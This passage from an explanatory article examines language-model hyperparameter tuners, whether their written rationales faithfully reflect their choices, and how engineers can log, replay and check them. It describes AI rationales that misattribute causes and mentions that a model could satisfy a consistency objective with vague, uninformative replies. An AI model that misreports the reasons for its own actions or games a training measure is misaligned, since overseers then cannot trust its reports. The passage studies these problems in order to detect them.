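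Knowing why a rule is still there is often more useful than knowing why the model wrote it. An engineer can change a number in the rule from 12 to 5 or 20, rerun the practice tasks and see whether the results change. A program makes this easy because it applies the same rule every time, whereas a language model may decide differently at each trial.

Readable code can also fail on new tasks. The three tuning programs scored 0.532, 0.531 and 0.279 on tasks they hadn't practised on. The last had scored 0.607 on its practice tasks but did worse than the fixed optimiser on the new ones. An engineer could easily find and understand the scheduled trials at evenly spread points in its code without realising that the program would do badly.

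The steered optimiser leaves less unexplained, because the model can choose only from a short list of options. One option ranks candidates by their predicted score plus √β times the prediction's uncertainty. If the model writes that the search should explore more and raises β from 1 to 4, uncertainty counts twice as much, so the change matches the stated aim. This match does not show whether that aim was the model's real reason.

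#### Handing over partway through

Chen and colleagues also tried letting the agent start the search and an ordinary optimiser finish it. On the tuning tasks, the agent chose the first eight of 25 new configurations. TuRBO, a form of Bayesian optimisation that searches in a region around the best point, chose the other 17. This combination scored 0.570 on the same four tasks, practically the same as the free agent, while TuRBO alone scored 0.475.

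This looks like the best compromise for an engineer who needs to explain most of the trials, since about two thirds of the tuning proposals came from a known procedure. TuRBO uses random draws, so the engineer has to save the random seed to reproduce its choices. Those choices also depend on the agent's earlier trials, which still lack a reliable explanation.

The result needs confirming on more tasks, because the best of three options tends to look better than it is. Handing over to two other optimisers scored only 0.524 and 0.533.

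### Training models to report their own decisions

If the language model has to keep making the choices, training may make its reports more accurate. Plunkett and colleagues taught GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose as 100 imaginary characters would, then improved the models' reports with a second round of training. They showed the models the correct weights for 50 of the characters and asked for the weights of the other 50, which the models had never been shown. They then swapped the two halves and averaged the results.

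GPT-4o's reports accounted for 29% of the variation in its actual weights before this second round of training and 55% afterwards. The models gave their reports in fresh conversations, so they couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices. Without either round of training, the models' reports correlated with the same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01.

Plunkett and colleagues also found that the training improved reports about preferences the models already had. They claim only that the reports became more accurate, not that the models were introspecting. The finding matters for tuning because nobody gives a tuner its preferences one by one.

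This is hard to apply to a tuner because the training needs correct answers. The researchers knew the weights because they had invented them, but an engineer doesn't know what drives a tuner. The engineer could measure it by editing logged decisions and replaying them. At 180 replies per decision, as in the earlier example, 500 training examples would take 90,000 replies. Inventing tuning styles with known weights would take fewer replies, but a tuner that learned to report those weights accurately might still misreport the reasons for its own choices.

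#### Rewarding consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a more general method. They argue that developers should train language models on groups of related replies, because each reply can look fine alone and still contradict the others. One version of their training objective is:

maximise L(θ) + λ × E[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)]

θ is the model's weights, and L(θ) measures how well the model does at its ordinary training task. The function φ compares two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and the model's replies to them, y₁ and y₂. It can be 0 if the replies are consistent and −1 if they aren't. E is the average over many such pairs, and λ determines how strongly consistency counts.

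For a tuner, x₁ could be the original history and x₂ the same history with the fact cited in the rationale changed. If the invented tuner's rationale for choosing 0.003 is trial B's higher learning rate, removing that difference should make low proposals much less common. In the earlier invented results, 21 of 30 proposals were still below 0.005 after this change. If each of those counts as inconsistent, the average φ is −21/30, or −0.7, so training would push the model to change its behavior.

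Training a tuner to give faithful rationales could change either its explanations or its choices. The tuner might start citing the allowed range, which is what actually determined its choices, or it might keep citing trial B's learning rate and start basing its choices on that. Both would make the rationale more faithful, but the second would also change the proposals, possibly for the worse. An engineer who wants better explanations without different behaviour would have to hold the choices fixed and train only the explanations.

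A tuner could also avoid contradictions by writing vague rationales, such as "several factors supported this value". Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model might satisfy a consistency measure with unhelpful replies, and recommend combining the measure with ordinary training goals. For a tuner, φ should also require the rationale to name a fact and state how the proposal would change without it.

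In tuning, a program can check whether two configurations fit the explanation by comparing them numerically, which has the advantage of not needing a person or a language model to judge. Pres and colleagues warn that people are easily persuaded by plausible rationales, so a judge could reward the wrong ones. Rewarding a model for how its reasoning reads can also make that reasoning less informative.

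The paper argues for this kind of training but reports no experiments of its own, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on a tuner. An engineer who tries it should reserve some kinds of fact for testing. If the training examples involve only past losses and learning rates, the tuner may learn to report those accurately but still never mention the allowed range.

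## Storing rationales and analysing them after the run

A rationale log stores each trial's input, rationale, configuration and score. An engineer can use it to replay a decision with shuffled scores or an edited rationale, which requires the tuner's original input. The log also supports analyses that work even if the rationales are unfaithful. In these, the engineer treats a rationale as a claim about the network and checks whether the claim was true, or whether the accompanying trial did well.

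### What to save for each trial

The table shows a log entry for the third trial of the running example. The forecast, seed and result are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact input | The full text sent to the tuner, including trials A and B and the allowed ranges |
| Model and sampling settings | A dated model version, the temperature and any token limit |
| Raw reply | The unedited text, with its fields in their original order |
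| Rationale | The higher learning rate made training overshoot |
| Configuration and its source | Learning rate 0.003, depth 4, proposed by the tuner |
| Forecast, saved before training | Loss of 0.185 |
| Result that would contradict the rationale | A learning rate of 0.03 does no worse than 0.01 at the same depth |
| Random seed for training | 17 |
| Result | Loss of 0.196 |

The exact input matters most, because the probability of each reply depends on it. Past configurations and scores are often not enough to rebuild it. *LLM-Guided ANN Index Optimization for Human-Object Interaction Retrieval* (Esmat, Lacewell and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to tune an image-search database. Besides this history, the prompt contains instructions for the current phase of the search, a diagnosis of the last result and, in later phases, a list of untried values. If an engineer rebuilds the prompt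 and gets one hint wrong, any change in the model's proposal might be due to that error.

Chan and Mora Jimenez rebuilt their tuner's inputs, but doing so requires the original prompt-building program and everything it used. Saving the text is easier and takes little space. A full 50-trial run by Esmat and colleagues used fewer than 250,000 tokens, roughly a megabyte of text.

A replay needs the same model as well as the exact input. A provider may point an undated model name to a newer version or withdraw the old version, so it is safer to run the replays soon after the search. Even then, a replay may not reproduce the logged reply. Zhang and colleagues note that a temperature of 0, which should make a model's output deterministic, doesn't always do so in practice.

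The log should record the source of each configuration, because the model may not have chosen it. When the model repeated an earlier configuration, Esmat and colleagues' program prompted it again and, after four failed attempts, picked a configuration at random. Without this record, an analyst could attribute a random configuration's success to the model's rationale.

The forecast has to be in the log before training starts, since a model that has seen the result can easily write a forecast to fit it. Recording what would prove the rationale wrong is also useful. In *AREAL-TIK* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an agent that rewrites programs for graphics processors records the expected effect of each change and the measurement that would contradict its reason. Asking for a forecast might change the proposal, as asking for a reason can, so an engineer could request the forecast in a separate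 call between the proposal and the training run.

### The one-line log in autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch keeps a much shorter record. In this public code project, a language-model agent repeatedly edits the script that trains a small language model. Each experiment trains for five minutes, and the score is the number of bits the model needs per byte of unseen text, so lower is better. VibeCodeHQ, a website about programming with AI, gives these sample entries:

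| Commit | Bits per byte | Memory (GB) | Status | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1b2c3d | 0.9979 | 44.0 | keep | baseline |
| b2c3d4e | 0.9932 | 44.2 | keep | increase LR to 0.04 |
| c3d4e5f | 1.0013 | 44.1 | discard | decrease batch size |

The commit identifies a saved version of the code. The agent makes one change at a time and keeps it only if the score improves. Otherwise it resets the code to the previous version, and the description may eventually be the only record of the discarded change.

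These descriptions record what changed but not why. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) prompted one version of the agent to state in one line what it changed and why. The agent wrote this line before the new code, so the stated reason could have influenced the code.

You can use a log like this to count how often changes to the learning rate helped, but not to replay a decision, because it omits the agent's input and the model version. It also has no forecasts, and a single five-minute run can't show whether a small improvement was luck.

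### Rationales that blame the wrong setting

In the running example, trials A and B differ in both learning rate and depth. Suppose that after the search the engineer trains the two missing combinations, with these invented results:

| | Depth 4 | Depth 3 | Effect of removing a layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.01 | 0.193 (trial A) | 0.217 | +0.024 |
| Learning rate 0.03 | 0.191 | 0.215 (trial B) | +0.024 |
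| Effect of the higher learning rate | −0.002 | −0.002 | |

Removing a layer raises the loss by 0.024 at both learning rates. The higher learning rate lowers the loss by 0.002 at both depths, though a difference this small could be noise. Together, these effects account for the whole 0.022 gap between trials A and B. The rationale was therefore wrong about which setting raised the loss, and the best of the four combinations uses the higher learning rate, contrary to the rationale's warning.

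These runs show that the rationale is false, but not whether it is faithful. In the earlier invented replays, the allowed range determined the proposal, so the rationale was also unfaithful.

#### A real attribution

GPT-4 made a similar attribution in a transcript from Zhang and colleagues. Between the first two trials, all five settings changed and the loss (an error rate) rose from 0.19283 to 0.19731. GPT-4's analysis mentioned only the higher learning rate and the smaller batch size.

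There may have been no meaningful difference between the two losses to explain. Every loss in the transcript is a whole number divided by 223, and these two are 43/223 and 44/223. This suggests that the researchers scored the networks on 223 examples and that the second network got one more wrong than the first.

For its third trial, GPT-4 proposed the first configuration again, and the loss it then discussed was 0.24664, or 55/223. If the transcript is complete, running the same configuration twice changed the result by 12 mistakes. GPT-4 didn't mention the repetition in its analysis. With that much noise, it is unclear whether batch size caused the later difference between losses of 0.179 and 0.215, which is only eight mistakes.

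#### Estimating importance from many trials

Variance-based importance is a more general way to check such attributions. It divides the variation in the loss among the settings and their interactions. In the running example, the average of the four losses is 0.204, and the calculation goes as follows:

- The average loss is 0.192 at depth 4 and 0.216 at depth 3. Each is 0.012 from the overall average, so depth contributes a variance of 0.012² = 0.000144.
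- The average loss is 0.205 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 0.203 at 0.03. Each is 0.001 from the overall average, so the learning rate contributes 0.001² = 0.000001.
- The total variance of the four losses is 0.000145, so nothing is left over for an interaction.

Depth therefore accounts for 0.000144 / 0.000145, or about 99% of the variation, and the learning rate for less than 1%.

A real log rarely contains every combination, so analysts usually fit a statistical model to all the trials, predict the loss throughout the allowed space, and divide the variance of those predictions. This method can't separate the effects of two settings that always changed together. With only trials A and B, any division of the effect between depth and learning rate would fit equally well, so the result would depend on the statistical model's assumptions.

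The result also depends on the range. The learning rate hardly matters between 0.01 and 0.03 in this example, but it could matter a great deal between 0.0001 and 0.1.

#### Changing one setting at a time

A tuner can make its log easier to interpret by starting with simple comparisons. In *Beyond the Trial-and-Error Loop*, Raina, Razaghi and colleagues (2026) tuned how a large language model's training is spread over many processors. An ordinary program first proposed 12 configurations that each varied one aspect of a baseline, so the researchers could attribute any improvement to the aspect that changed. A language model then read the log of these trials and proposed combinations.

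The best of the 12 had a projected speed of 4,036 tokens per second per processor, compared with 4,908 for the language model's first proposal, which combined several changes. An engineer who wants both the speed and an explanation could try the combination first, then undo one change at a time to see which mattered.

The paper's headline result is that its best configuration ran at a measured 4,402 tokens per second, 27% faster than a published reference. But the reference used 16-bit numbers and the new configuration used a faster 8-bit format, so some of the gain may come from the format rather than the agent's other choices.

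### Analyses that don't need faithful rationales

#### Scoring the forecasts

If the tuner forecasts each loss before training, an engineer can measure how well the tuner predicts the network's behaviour. The table continues the running example with four invented trials. The simple forecast is that each trial's loss will equal the best loss so far, which starts at 0.193.

| Tuner's forecast | Simple forecast | Result | Tuner's error | Simple forecast's error |
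|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.185 | 0.193 | 0.196 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| 0.188 | 0.193 | 0.197 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| 0.181 | 0.193 | 0.190 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.201 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

The tuner's average error is 0.010, about twice that of the simple forecast, because it predicted too low a loss every time. Yet it ranked the four trials correctly. Its forecasts would be misleading in a plan that depends on reaching a certain loss, but they could help an engineer decide which of several proposals to train first.

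Raina and colleagues found this pattern in real forecasts, although the forecasts came from a program that combines short measurements with simulation. The two top configurations they ran on the full cluster were 10.3% and 10.7% slower than projected. In tests on three models, the projections ranked nearly all the configurations correctly and always picked the fastest. A language model's forecasts may be much worse, so an engineer should check the errors and the ranking separately.

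Accurate forecasts don't make the rationales faithful. A tuner might predict losses well from the best trial so far and still write about overshooting.

#### Finding repeated mistakes

A program can search the log for duplicate configurations, values outside the allowed range and crashes with the same cause. Ferreira and colleagues counted how often tuners proposed a network too large for the processor's memory. Random search did this in 56% of its trials, and two conventional optimisers did so in 11% and 16%. Two versions of LLAMBO, which uses a language model to predict scores, did so in 48% and 61%.

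Ferreira and colleagues write that both versions of LLAMBO received the full history and apparently failed to learn which regions to avoid. But they report in their appendix that the version with the 61% failure rate hid failed trials from the language model, so the model couldn't have learned from them. A log of the model's exact inputs would show whether it failed to learn from failed trials or never received them.

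A low failure rate can also be a bad sign. A language model that proposed configurations directly ran out of memory in only 1% of its trials, but it mostly made tiny changes. Its best score averaged 0.9904, close to the starting configuration's score of about 0.991.

#### Counting what paid off

An engineer can sort the trials by type of change and compare success rates. It is safer to take the type from the configurations than from the rationales, because a tuner doesn't always make the change its rationale describes. The engineer could also analyse the rationales themselves, for example by checking whether trials with a rationale about overshooting improved the loss more often than others.

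If proposals whose rationales mention overshooting turned out to do better, the engineer could give priority to proposals with that rationale. The finding would not show that concern about overshooting led the tuner to make them, because the same history might have produced both the rationale and the good proposal.

#### Finding hypotheses for new runs

A rationale can contain a good idea even if it did not influence the tuner. An engineer can therefore collect claims that appear in many rationales and look for those that no pair of trials has tested. In the running example, the claim about overshooting leads to the two missing runs. The claim was false, but testing it showed that depth mattered.

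A pattern found after a run has to be tested on new runs. If an engineer searches 200 trials for patterns and then uses the same 200 trials to confirm them, some will pass by chance.

### One good override among 88

Examples chosen from a log because they are impressive can mislead. Ferreira and colleagues developed Centaur, which combines a language model with CMA-ES. CMA-ES is a conventional optimiser that draws configurations from a normal distribution and shifts it towards good results. On about 30% of trials, the language model receives the optimiser's proposal and internal state and can replace the proposal.

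The paper describes one such replacement in detail. In trial 136 of one run, the replacement led to a score of 0.9837, the best in that run up to that point.

| Setting | Optimiser's proposal | Language model's replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | All long-range | All short-range |
| Batch size per step on the processor | 61 | 64 |
| Total batch size | 133,143 | 131,072 |
| One of the learning rates | 0.208 | 0.3 |

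Ferreira and colleagues explain that short-range attention saves memory, that powers of two suit the hardware, and that good configurations tended to have learning rates nearer 0.3. They present the attention pattern as an example of knowledge that the optimiser lacks. These reasons are sensible, but they are the researchers' own. The prompt told the language model to reply only with a JSON object and no explanation, its thinking mode was off, and its reply contains no reasons for the changes.

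The example also doesn't establish that the replacement was better than the optimiser's original proposal in trial 136. The paper gives no score for that proposal, which might also have set a record. Several settings changed together, so the score can't show which of them helped.

Over that full run, however, the language model chose the configuration in 88 of 275 trials (32%) but produced only six of the 24 improvements on the best score so far (25%).

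| | Trials | Improvements | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 88 | 6 | 6.8% |
| CMA-ES | 187 | 18 | 9.6% |

This doesn't mean the language model did harm. If its trials had been as likely as those of CMA-ES to find improvements, it would have produced about eight of the 24, so six could easily be chance. The count also doesn't reflect the size of each improvement. CMA-ES learns from every result, so a trial by the language model may have helped it find a better configuration later.

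Comparing whole runs avoids having to divide the credit. With a 27-billion-parameter language model, Centaur's average best score over three runs was 0.9763, compared with 0.9785 for CMA-ES alone. But CMA-ES's results varied a lot, and Centaur's depended on how many of the trials the language model took, which could not have been inferred from trial 136. Over two runs at each setting, Centaur's average improved to 0.9746 when the model took half of the trials but worsened to 0.9902 when it took 80%.

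### Giving the records back to the tuner

A log can also be part of the tuner's input, as in AgentHPO. Keeping the model's earlier replies in the conversation has the same effect. Experiments that remove stored records show some benefit from keeping them, but the records contain much more than rationales.

Yan and colleagues tested several versions of their system on a program for attention, a central operation in language models. The table gives averages over five runs.

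| Version | Speed-up over the starting program | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 2.52 times | 7 million |
| Without stored history | 2.50 times | 10 million |
| Every change starts from the best program so far | 2.00 times | 13 million |

Removing the history hardly affected the final speed, but the agent used about 43% more tokens. Speed fell much more when every change had to start from the best program so far, which is the rule autoresearch follows. In a related search, the full system kept a change that hadn't produced a new best program, and a later change built on it cut one measured delay from about 0.21 to 0.10 milliseconds. An engineer may therefore gain more by keeping discarded programs than by keeping explanations of why they failed.

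However, the two reduced versions are hard to reconcile. According to the paper, the agent without history could also use only the best program so far and its latest test results, yet it did almost as well as the full system.

Esmat and colleagues ran their database tuner three times with the history and three times without it. All three runs with the history reached a score of 299, and none of the others did. They call this a "binary reliability switch", but the average scores were 300.3 with the history and 296.9 without it, a difference of only 1.1% that falls on either side of the 299 threshold. If history made no difference and three of the six runs reached 299, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that those three were the runs with history.

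The history seemed to help the tuner keep improving. Between trials 10 and 50, its average score rose by 4.3 points with the history and by 0.1 without it. However, that history contained only configurations and results. The model wrote its reasoning in every reply, but the program left it out of the next prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether old rationales are useful.

#### Results and lessons

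*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer test. The researchers studied four systems that store experience from past tasks, such as shopping on a website or answering science questions. Some of the experience was stored raw, as a step-by-step record of what an agent did, and the rest was condensed into general lessons. They shuffled, corrupted or replaced each kind and measured how well the agents then did.

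The agents usually did much worse with damaged raw records, but damaging the lessons often made little difference. In one system that stored only lessons, removing them lowered the success rate on all four groups of web tasks, yet corrupted lessons, irrelevant ones and even strings of symbols worked about as well as the real ones. The pattern was similar for larger models and for recent ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, though on some knowledge-heavy questions the raw records and the lessons mattered about equally.

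The configurations and scores in a tuning log resemble raw records, while the rationales are closer to lessons. If tuners behave like these agents, feeding back old rationales would make little difference to results, whether they were right or wrong. But Zhao and colleagues mainly measured success rates, and a wrong lesson could change what an agent does without changing how often it succeeds. Similarly, shuffled scores can change a proposal without changing the final loss.

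#### How a wrong rationale could persist

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a wrong rationale persists once it is in the prompt, but it could. Suppose the tuner reads at every trial that higher learning rates make training overshoot. It may then propose only values of 0.01 or less and never try 0.03 with depth 4, the combination whose result would refute the rationale. As the search continues and trials at low learning rates accumulate, the question looks more settled.

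One rationale in the transcript from Zhang and colleagues may not match the trial results. After a trial with one layer and a width of 1,024, GPT-4 wrote that reducing the depth and increasing the width had helped. The next network had two layers and a width of 512, so it was deeper and narrower. It did better, and GPT-4 wrote that reducing the depth and increasing the width "continues to be effective". The statement isn't plainly false, because the new network was shallower and wider than the first one, but the latest improvement followed the opposite change. Several trials later, after a worse result, GPT-4 wrote that reducing the depth and increasing the width might not always help.

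This transcript can't show that the old sentence caused the new one, since GPT-4 might have written the same thing from the scores alone. An engineer could test this by replaying a later decision with the old rationale kept, deleted, or replaced by one that attributes the poor result to the depth. To see whether the effect lasts, the engineer would have to run each version of the loop for several more trials, because the harm comes from the trials the tuner no longer proposes.

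Until someone has done this, the safer design is to save the rationales but give the tuner only the configurations and scores. Zhang and colleagues found that this worked about as well as keeping the whole conversation. If an engineer wants to feed back lessons, each one should come with the trials that support it and a note of whether anyone has tested it. The program can also reserve a few trials for configurations that might contradict a lesson. In the running example, one trial with a learning rate of 0.03 and depth 4 would have been enough to cast doubt on the claim about overshooting.
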